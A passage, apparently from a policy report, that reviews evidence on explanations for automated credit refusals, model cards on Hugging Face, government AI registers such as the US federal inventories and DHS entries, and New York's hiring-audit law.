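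People are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so a smaller share of the unappealed denials would have been reversed. But if the plans would have reversed even one in five of them, more than 600,000 further mistakes went uncorrected. A high rate of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that a system works well when hardly anyone appeals. It could equally mean that the first decisions are careless.

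Contesting the data behind a decision often works too, but fewer people benefit at each step. In a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission described a study in which 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help. About 26% found at least one error that might matter. After they disputed these errors, 21% of all participants got a correction and 13% had a credit score change, but only about 5% gained enough to move into a better risk category, where a loan might cost less. Most people who receive a refusal letter don't have such expert help in reading their reports.

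### Satisfaction is a poor measure

Many experiments on explanations for affected people measure how fair the process seemed. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues described loan decisions to 267 people. Explanations improved participants' opinion of the information they received, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Adding human oversight had no detectable effect. But the loans were imaginary and nobody appealed, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone win an appeal.

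People can also prefer one explanation to another even when it helps them no more. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict a simple AI system's decisions. Counterfactual explanations improved their predictions compared with no explanation, but no more than explanations that stated the causes of a decision. Participants still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more.

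A company that judges its refusal letters by applicants' satisfaction could therefore choose the wording that produces the fewest appeals. Appeals might be low because applicants understood and accepted a correct decision, or because a pleasant letter discouraged people who had good grounds to object. The company could tell which only by checking a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

There is good evidence from real borrowers that prompting people to view their credit scores can help them improve their own prospects. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) describes an experiment with more than 400,000 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender. Customers chosen at random received regular messages that they could view their score. They became less likely to fall behind on their debts than customers who received no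 messages, and their scores rose slightly. One possible reason, suggested by a survey, is that they were less likely to overestimate their scores.

The average effects were small, partly because many people never looked at their scores. But even a small effect is worthwhile when a message costs almost nothing. The effect came from borrowers changing their behavior, while the scoring system stayed the same. That is the right outcome for someone who has been paying late. But a borrower who has always paid on time, and whose score is low because of an error, needs the error corrected. Advice about paying her bills won't help her.

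### Whose job is it to complain?

Edwards and Veale (2017) argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. Those with the most to lose from an automated refusal are often the least able to fight it. For example, someone who needs a car loan to keep her job can't wait years for a court to decide what the lender should have told her.

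The two credit cases support this objection. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won an enforceable ruling in 2019 and was still in court in 2025 over the same explanation. Neither CJEU judgment ended its dispute, because the Court interprets the law and then returns the case to the national court.

However, one persistent person can obtain a rule for everybody, because the CJEU's interpretation binds other national courts that face a similar issue. The Court first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). It paused CK's case to wait for that judgment, then built on it. Because of CK's dispute over €10 a month, companies in Austria cannot refuse an explanation merely by citing the country's general exception for trade secrets.

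Companies can try to keep a case from setting a precedent. SCHUFA argued that the CJEU should not answer the questions in OQ's case, partly because SCHUFA had already erased her score. The argument failed, but a company may avoid a ruling altogether if it gives a persistent complainant what she wants early enough. A precedent also helps people only if it is enforced, a problem CK faced even after winning a final judgment.

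So the reply is most useful to people supported by an organization. The GDPR allows nonprofit groups to bring complaints on people's behalf, and a group that handles hundreds of refusals can notice a pattern that a single applicant could not. In another Dutch case, six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court upheld claims by drivers against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, and ordered both to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. According to Turki, what the drivers obtained became important to their claims.

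A rule that applies without a complaint is better still for people who will never complain. The American notice works this way, and so does Article 22 when courts treat it as a prohibition.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to weaken both the prohibition and the right of access. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposed Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A company could more easily argue that automation was necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made the decision. It could also resist a request for personal data by arguing that the person wanted it for a purpose other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Turki describes a trade union institute's study that concludes that cases like the Uber drivers' would become harder to win.

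The national governments have been more cautious. The first draft of their joint position appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dealt with abusive access requests, such as requests that people offer to withdraw in return for some benefit. The governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. The two sides must then negotiate, so the existing rights remain in force for now.

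Banning requests made to gather evidence would hurt people with real grievances, because people usually ask how a system judged them when they are already disputing the result. A ban limited to abusive requests could avoid this harm.

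## What model cards have changed

Developers mostly write model cards by choice, whereas American lenders are legally required to explain why they turn down applicants. The inventors of the model card hoped it would discourage people from using a model for the wrong task, and that writing one would lead developers to test their models more thoroughly.

### The original design

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every model they release. At the time, developers usually reported how well a model did on a whole test set, which can hide poor results for a small group. For example, researchers had shown that commercial face recognition systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, but only after companies had put the systems into use.

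A model card should break results down by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory jobs, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A lender's model could likewise have acceptable error rates for women and for Black applicants while misjudging Black women far more often.

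The proposal names seven groups of readers. Four build AI or know it well, and the other three are policymakers, organizations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by its results. The list does not include operators such as the loan officer. Mitchell and colleagues match only a few entries to particular readers, so the last column below is mostly an inference from what each section contains.

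| Section | What it should contain | Who could use it most |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, license and contact address | Everyone, though the type of model mainly helps engineers |
| Intended use | The tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Organizations choosing a model |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Organizations whose users or conditions are unusual |
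| Metrics | How the developer measured performance and chose any cutoff | Engineers and regulators |
| Evaluation data | The test data, and why the developer chose them | Researchers and regulators checking the results |
| Training data | Ideally as much detail as for the test data, or at least how many people from each group they include | Researchers looking for the source of a bias |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Regulators, and lawyers for affected people |
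| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them | Policymakers and the public |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, and advice on use | Organizations about to use the model, and their operators |

One of the two sample cards covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did much better. The card recorded this improvement but did not cause it, since users had already noticed the problem and the developers had worked on it. Mitchell and colleagues suggested only that writing cards routinely might help teams find such faults earlier. They warned that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity, and they also recommended outside audits.

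### What developers leave blank

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, adopted the model card as its standard documentation. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site on October 1, 2022. Only 32,111, or 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

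| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were most likely to describe how they had trained the model, which they already knew. Even the evaluation sections often lacked the results by group that model cards were originally designed to report, because they tended to give one overall score. In the cards for the 100 most popular models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not meant for commercial products. Model-building software had apparently produced about 85% of the environmental sections from a template.

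Hugging Face's promotion of model cards seems to have had little effect on what developers wrote. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 documents from several sources, including 50 Hugging Face cards. Those cards contained about as much as documents on the software-sharing site GitHub that were not presented as model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias.

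Later studies found safety information in more model cards, but it often lacked detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) checked 100 Hugging Face cards and found safety evaluations in roughly 65% and uses to avoid in roughly 60%, though the safety sections were often superficial. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most downloaded models as of January 11, 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had safety-specific information. But many developers gave only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how they had tested it.

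These figures don't show that developers became four times as candid after 2022, because the three studies used different samples and looked for different things, and popular models already had fuller cards in 2022. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered more models and had less encouraging results. It used software to convert the documentation of 97,940 models into standard lists of contents. The software could fill in the basic identifying fields for every model, but information on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was weak or missing.

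Among widely used models, greater popularity does not seem to lead developers to write more. Chae and colleagues found that, among the top 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance information a card contained. The developer's identity mattered more. Google and Meta used more safety terms than the Chinese developer Qwen.

Most of the gaps are probably not attempts to hide information. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 developers who share language models on Hugging Face. Only 22% said they fully documented more than four-fifths of the models they released. Nearly two-thirds said time pressure often or always got in the way, while about 13% said the same of competition.

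### Forty-two new cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a card affects a model's use. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team added 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the week after, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

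Downloads might have changed anyway, so the researchers also followed 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They used the same method as the study of surgeons' report cards, called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (with new cards, after − before) − (without new cards, after − before)

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for models without them, so the estimated effect was about zero. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

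Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within the three weeks after both uploads. With only 16 models in the successful batch, a few that became popular by chance could account for much of the rise. The experiment gives some reason to think that cards attract users, but no reliable estimate of how many.

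Even a clear rise in downloads would show only that more people had adopted the models, not that they used them more safely. The models themselves stayed the same. A good card might reduce downloads, which would count as a failure by this experiment's measure. For example, if a card stated that a model for reading chest X-rays had never been tested on children, a children's hospital should choose something else.

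### Does writing a card change the writer?

The engineers imagined earlier, who discover while writing a card that they never tested their system on patients over 80, illustrate the second benefit Mitchell and colleagues hoped for. Bhat and colleagues came closest to testing for it. They built DocML, a panel beside a programmer's code that lists the sections of a model card, describes what belongs in each, and warns about empty ones when the programmer exports the card. They asked 16 people with experience building models to improve a flawed card and to develop and document a new model. Half used DocML.

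Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, for instance by noting that the model used race, and none of the eight without it did. Because of a technical fault, one of those three could use DocML only at the end of the second task. The difference could easily be luck. If three of the 16 people would have written about ethics with or without DocML, chance would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. Leaving out the person who had the fault raises that to one time in five.

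The researchers had also made the original card contradict the code in three places. People with DocML corrected nine of a possible 24 contradictions, and those without it corrected ten. DocML may have widened the range of subjects people wrote about, but it did not help them find more mistakes.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory can't test such prompts well, since both groups had just been told about model cards. They also measured only how people documented their models, so the study doesn't show whether anyone built a fairer one. Outside the laboratory, voluntary tools have had few users. Google released a free toolkit for writing model cards in 2020, and the researchers found only one GitHub project with a card made with it.

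Developers can now have a language model write the model card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a system that draws on a model's files and research paper. Without the paper, the system left considerably more sections empty, which suggests that it relies heavily on what developers have already written elsewhere. Such a system could save developers time, the lack of which is the obstacle they mention most, and give readers a fuller card. But software cannot accurately report a test that nobody ran, and a developer who never sees the blank section may not notice that the test is missing. It would be better for the software to return blank sections to the developer as questions.

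The evidence on developers is therefore limited. Prompts in the software they already use may get them to write about more subjects, but none of these studies shows that writing a card led anyone to retrain, restrict or withdraw a model. Examining published cards would miss many such cases, because a developer who fixes a fault while writing a card has little reason to mention it. A better experiment would randomly assign some teams to write a card before they finish a model, then compare their finished models with those of the other teams.

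### What vendors tell public buyers

Buyers have more power than most readers of a model card because they can refuse to pay. In 2023, American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which wrote a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions for companies selling AI to public agencies. More than 300 public organizations have used it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

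Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One vendor that did give a number reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor had tested its product on public data, which would have made the results easier for buyers to interpret and compare.

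The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed FactSheets, and many vendors treated theirs as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors also worried that competitors would read their answers, either in the registry or through public records requests. They worried about this much more than the developers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey did, perhaps because those developers were already giving their models away. Some vendors could not have answered fully anyway, because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data it was trained on.

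Public buyers wanted different things from the same document. A finance specialist in a small city cared only about how a product would solve a problem, while an AI program manager in a larger one was "always thinking about training data". Staff often lack the expertise to judge a technical answer. The coalition mainly checks that FactSheets are complete, so each agency must decide whether to believe them. Some agencies rely instead on general certificates, such as those for information security, which don't show whether a model is biased.

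Agencies got more out of a FactSheet when they used it to start a conversation with the vendor. If a vendor writes that human reviewers deal with bias, for example, the agency can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. One city privacy specialist described a vendor that answered willingly, if imperfectly, because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using FactSheets this way, and relying on audits, trials and tests to judge quality.

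Their study can't show whether FactSheets alter purchases, because it did not compare purchases made with and without them. Records of contracts that an agency refused or rewrote after reading a FactSheet would be better evidence. FactSheets could also become a formality. Vendors must complete one to join the coalition, and in practice to sell to its members, so a vendor may give vague answers and still gain access to buyers.

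The American label for clinical AI was close to a compulsory model card for the health sector. It prescribed specific items, whereas vendors left many fields on the FactSheet blank, so hospitals were more likely than cities to receive particular facts. But there is no good evidence that hospitals chose better tools as a result. Once the requirement ends, hospitals will have to ask vendors for this information, as cities do now.

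There is somewhat better evidence that documentation matters to programmers who choose free models for their own software. Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 95 of them. Of those who rated the information they use, 37.5% called documentation critical, almost as many as called model size critical. When information was missing, they searched elsewhere, ran their own tests, or switched to another model. Switching gives a developer a reason to write a better card, if the developer finds out why users left. However, only about 5% of the invited programmers took part, and those who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer.

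Model cards help buyers draw up a shortlist and decide what to ask, but they are a poor basis for the final choice. A city considering a system to flag benefit claims for fraud should ask the vendor in confidence for the system's error rates by group, then check the answer by running the system on past claims whose correct outcome the city already knows.

### Affected people and the public

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected people would use cards to pursue remedies. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards, including five that earlier studies had praised, with 43 ethical requirements for documenting AI models. All ten covered the quality of the model's data, training or results, but none covered how to explain the model's individual predictions or how someone could contest a harmful one.

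The refused loan applicant would have trouble using even an excellent card. Unlike her refusal letter, which has its own faults, the card would not be about her case. She also doesn't know which model the lender uses, so she can't look it up. If the lender adapted another company's published model, the card would describe the original and could not mention the lender's own data or its cutoff of 620. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

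None of these studies tested whether members of the public read model cards, and there is little reason to expect that they do. They would depend on intermediaries, such as journalists and campaign groups, who face many inconsistently organized documents. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation they reviewed, with information on how to use a model appearing under 97 of them. They also had language models search for and score the public documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3 in total, so a journalist or campaign group could now compare hundreds of models.

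But such a score measures whether a developer has covered a subject, so a false statement would earn more points than a blank. To find out whether a card is true, an intermediary has to test the model. Anyone with suitable equipment can test a model that is free to download, and a card that identifies its test data and gives results for each group provides more specific claims to check than a general warning that the model may be biased.

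## What government algorithm registers have changed

Like a refused loan applicant who doesn't know which model her lender uses, someone who loses a government benefit may not know that a program flagged her claim, let alone who built it. She could find out from a government algorithm register. Supporters of these registers also hope that officials will take more care with systems they have to describe in public.

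### From two cities to national lists

Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish algorithm registers in September 2020, as Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) recount in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* Britain introduced a national standard for describing algorithms in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, and Canada published its first in November 2025. In the United States, a 2020 executive order told federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later made this a legal requirement.

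Few governments require agencies to list their uses of AI. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, cite a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Governments in 35 of the 36 countries surveyed used AI, but only three reported a compulsory list of its uses. Another ten had lists that agencies could contribute to voluntarily.

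An entry usually gives the system's name, its purpose and the office responsible for it. Beyond that, the lists differ.

| List | What an entry covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch national register | General information, responsible use, and how the system works | No separate field for training data |
| Eurocities standard, which nine cities helped develop | Training data, performance monitoring, human intervention and how to object | Cities join by choice |
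| Canada's federal register | Purpose, users, stage of development, data sources, expected results and developer | Little on how staff learn to use the system |
| US federal inventory for 2025 | Purpose, benefits, outputs, data and vendor | Questions about safeguards only for some systems |

One short entry can hardly serve all five groups of readers named in a proposal for a German national register: citizens, public authorities, supervisory bodies, civil society and academics, and private companies.

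Peljto and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Esther Nieuwenhuizen asked Dutch oversight authorities and watchdog groups about their country's registers. The respondents found the information of limited use, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that registers should be written for intermediaries if the aim is to hold governments to account. That is sensible, because lawyers and reporters, unlike most citizens, have a reason to search hundreds of entries.

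### What governments leave out

Officials decide which systems go on a register. In a 2022 critique summarized by Peljto and colleagues, Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argued that Amsterdam and Helsinki had registered mostly uncontroversial systems and left out sensitive ones, such as those for predictive policing and detecting welfare fraud. When Nieuwenhuizen studied Dutch municipalities, more than half had registered no algorithms.

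The definition of AI can also exclude risky systems. The European Commission's guidelines list linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical methods, as examples of what is not AI. A benefits office could use either method in a system that scores claims for fraud, and a register limited to AI would omit that system.

Canada's register lists 409 systems from only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that agencies had deployed 86% of the systems for internal use, and that most entries emphasized efficiency. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Few explained how staff learned to interpret the system's results or what they should do when it was uncertain.

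An internal tool can still affect outsiders. One Canadian system highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The officer makes the decision, but someone could miss out on a job if the system fails to highlight an important detail. An employer or worker reading the register entry would need to know how often the system misses such details.

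Germany has no federal register of AI systems. At least five separate initiatives publish information about them, and the same system sometimes appears on several platforms under different names. Peljto and colleagues compared the two main platforms with the proposal for a national register and found the largest gaps in information about training data and risk assessments. The comparison is somewhat harsh because neither platform began as a full public register, but Germans have no better source.

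Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries, separating questions that a register didn't include from questions that officials left blank. Registers rarely included questions about appeals, risks, the legal basis for a system or outside evaluation, the subjects an affected person or her lawyer would care about most. Registers with more questions often had many blanks, so adding questions doesn't by itself produce answers. Where two lists covered the same country, only some systems appeared on both, so the length of a register is a poor measure of how much AI a government uses.

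### The European database

The European Union's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems. Providers must register their systems, and public authorities must register the ones they use. The public can't see the section for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which covers some of the uses that can harm people most.

The amendments adopted in July 2026 nearly removed another group of entries. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even in a listed field such as hiring, for example because the system does only a minor task. The Commission proposed that providers no longer register these systems. The European Parliament and the national governments restored the duty to register but simplified the content of the entries, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing. The Parliament's summary describes the change as a way to cut companies'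 costs.

Restoring the duty to register mattered more than the lost detail. Without it, outsiders could not have told whether a provider had exempted its system or ignored the law, a situation known as null compliance. Even a short entry lets a journalist ask why a company thinks its hiring software is harmless, and lets an authority ask for the assessment that the provider must keep on file. But the database will be of little use until the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

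### Three years of American inventories

The early American inventories were unreliable. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed. GAO later recommended that the Department of Homeland Security verify its entries, and the department agreed. The Small Business Administration did not publish any inventory until March 2026, two months after that year's deadline, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

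Most studies of registers examine a single edition, so they can't show whether entries improve. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The number of entries grew from 710 to 2,133 and then to 3,611. Entries had no permanent identifiers, so the researchers matched them by name, description and office, and checked the less certain matches by hand. They matched 1,332 uses of AI across the 2024 and 2025 editions.

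The questions changed every year. The 2023 file had ten fields, the next had 62, and the latest has 36. The 2025 edition added a question on whether operators had been trained. It dropped questions on whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, how the agency told people it was using AI, and whether they could opt out. Agencies also reported common commercial tools separately, without describing individual uses. Of 45 agencies, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but the list doesn't show what data staff give it.

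Agencies classify their own AI systems, and the classification determines how much they must disclose. In 2024 agencies labeled systems as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. For 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules, merged the first two labels into "high-impact". The new label covers a system whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must answer the questions on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact systems already in use.

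Of the 272 linked uses that agencies had considered rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, they classified 228 as high-impact in 2025. They no longer had to answer those questions for the other 44, about one in six. Agencies moved 16 of the 44 into a category for systems that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the agency has decided are not, which requires a written reason. They classified the remaining 28 as "not high-impact", which requires no written reason, and 18 of those entries gave none.

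Written reasons were often uninformative too. For all 32 of its systems in the presumed category, the Justice Department gave the same sentence, which repeated the official definition. The entry for one of them, the commercial search tool LexisNexis Accurint, described the same outputs in 2024 and 2025, but in 2025 the department no longer had to answer the question about an impact assessment. It had left that question blank in 2024.

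Some of the 44 changes may have been correct, since an agency can overestimate a system's effects at first, but readers can't tell which ones. Two Justice Department offices also disagreed about PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, and the Bureau of Prisons did not. The bureau's classification is harder to understand because it holds the prisoners.

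The definition encourages agencies to classify systems low, because they can argue that a human makes the final decision and the AI only helps. The CJEU rejected a similar argument about credit scores after considering how heavily lenders relied on them. In the United States, the agency using the system judges its own reliance on it.

### More answers, from one department

Agencies left fewer required answers blank in 2025, but most of the change came from two departments. Das and colleagues found this by comparing only questions that the same system had to answer in both years.

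| Question | Newly answered in 2025 | Justice Department's share | Newly blank in 2025 | Veterans Affairs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data the system uses | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Whether it uses personal information | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Whether it has a security approval | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

The Justice Department left the question about personal information blank in every 2024 entry that required an answer, then answered it in every such entry in 2025. Veterans Affairs went from answering it almost every time to leaving it blank in all 159 entries. These changes show how the two departments filled in a form, but provide almost no evidence about whether their systems became safer or more intrusive.

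In 2024 Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. The department's 2025 entry for the score omitted these useful facts, leaving the questions about data and demographic traits blank, although nothing indicates that the system had changed.

Agencies also reported little about safeguards. They left the question on potential impacts blank for 44.9% of the high-impact systems in use, and 94 of the 102 blanks came from Veterans Affairs. Only 18.1% of the systems required to answer the question on operator training had an established program.

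The researchers used the combined file as it stood in April 2026, so some of these blanks were answers that came late. Veterans Affairs later filled in nine fields on safeguards for its 90 high-impact systems in use, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. But a reader of the combined file could not have known whether a missing answer was late, refused or no longer required.

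A register entry can change a great deal even when no field is left blank, as the entry for one Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system shows. Starting in 2019, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used the system, Hurricane Score, to rate from one to five how likely people were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending.

| | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of error | False positives and bias | False positives |
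| Country of origin | Among the traits the system used | No longer listed |
| Contesting a score | An established process | No appeal, because the law precludes it |

DHS did not explain any of these changes, so it is unclear whether ICE stopped using country of origin or only stopped mentioning it. Dropping the factor would be worth announcing. If ICE still uses it, someone with a high score would want to see the 2024 entry, which mentioned it.

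### What made agencies act

In its July 2026 update, DHS listed Hurricane Score as retired, along with a tool that ICE used to screen job applicants' résumés, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, guessed that Hurricane Score had not worked as ICE intended. There is no evidence that the inventory caused either retirement.

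There is better evidence that a binding deadline changed agencies' behavior. OMB had ordered agencies to put minimum safeguards on high-impact systems by April 3, 2026, or stop using them. The safeguards included testing, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or ended every use that did not comply, and NASA said it had removed some. Veterans Affairs moved four systems back to development or retired them.

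Agencies could also avoid the deadline by reclassifying a system. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact, which is plausible for general office software. A change by Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, is harder to defend. In July it downgraded an identity-checking tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards, and ICE moved a license plate reader back to "pilot" after listing it as operational since September 2025. It also deleted its answers, which had said only that work was in progress.

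FedScoop could spot these changes because DHS had published an earlier version of the inventory. The inventory was useful in this way, but the changes have so far led only to awkward questions, not to any known penalty. DHS had missed the deadline by about three months. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. DHS has since adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on particular uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

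Reporters have usually revealed AI systems before agencies listed them in the inventory. ICE agents began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by their faces or fingerprints, in May 2025. The news site 404 Media revealed it in June, and Democratic members of Congress then asked DHS about its accuracy and legal basis, according to 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE's New Facial Recognition App*. DHS did not list the app until January 2026.

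The entry did add facts that the reporters lacked. It officially confirmed for the first time that NEC, a Japanese technology company, supplied the facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. It also showed that ICE was using the app without a finished impact assessment or any way for people to appeal, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Critics could now quote the department's own answers, but ICE was still using the app in April.

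The January inventory was also misleading about the translation software ICE uses in immigration interviews. DHS listed it as not yet deployed, but the July update gave a start date of June 2025. A lawyer who checked the inventory after a client was misunderstood in an interview that winter would have had no reason to ask whether software had done the translating.

Registers may do more good inside government. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in an entry made Dutch civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks. She called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". This reflection is a modest outcome, and Peljto and colleagues, who summarize her findings, report no case in which it led anyone to withdraw a system.

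### Tidy entries and the need for a list

Besides objecting to missing entries, Cath and Jansen warn that a register can become "ethics theater", in which a city gets credit for openness while its most disputed systems stay out of view. A neat description can also make a political choice look like a technical one. For example, an entry that describes a fraud detector as a tool for "more efficient case review" invites questions about its accuracy, but not about whether the city should be investigating those families.

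The usual reply is that nobody can audit a system without knowing it exists. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* defends the American inventories despite their many blanks, and DHS's record partly supports that defense. Its 2024 inventory covered 158 active uses, up from 67 the year before, and resolved inconsistencies in the earlier version, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. Das and colleagues also needed published inventories to find the 44 reclassified systems and the two labels for PATTERN.

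The reply is right about what an auditor needs, but it holds only if the list includes the systems that most need an audit. An auditor working from Amsterdam's early register would have examined the uncontroversial ones. Of the five tests of an enabling disclosure, registers most often fail the two that require a check outside the discloser's control and a consequence for failure. Agencies paused systems when the April deadline supplied a consequence. A confidential list can also support an audit, so the case for publishing one depends on whether outsiders would notice things that officials miss or prefer to ignore, as they did with Mobile Fortify.

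Outsiders can also compile registers. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, keeps its own list of automated tools in government, drawn largely from freedom of information requests. The charity can include systems that a department might prefer not to publicize, and it has no incentive to describe them favorably. But it can list only what someone has asked about and officials have agreed to release, and it can't make a department correct an old answer. An official register could be far more complete if anyone enforced it. A 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions, cited by Peljto and colleagues, found that none had comprehensive, legally enforceable disclosure standards. Until that changes, the charity's list is useful partly as a check on the official one, because a member of parliament can ask a minister why a tool appears only on the charity's list.

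Das and colleagues recommend simple changes to the American inventories. Agencies would give each system a permanent identifier and explain any move into or out of the high-impact category. Public files would show whether a missing answer is late or lawfully withheld. Old entries would stay visible beside new ones, which would help affected people most, because a lawyer for someone whom Hurricane Score rated in 2024 needs to know how the system worked then.

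## Compulsory public reports by employers and online platforms

New York City makes private employers publish audits of their automated hiring tools, and the European Union makes online platforms report on how they moderate content. Anyone can find out which large platforms must report, but an outsider usually can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law.

### The New York audit

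New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. An applicant can ask for another process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

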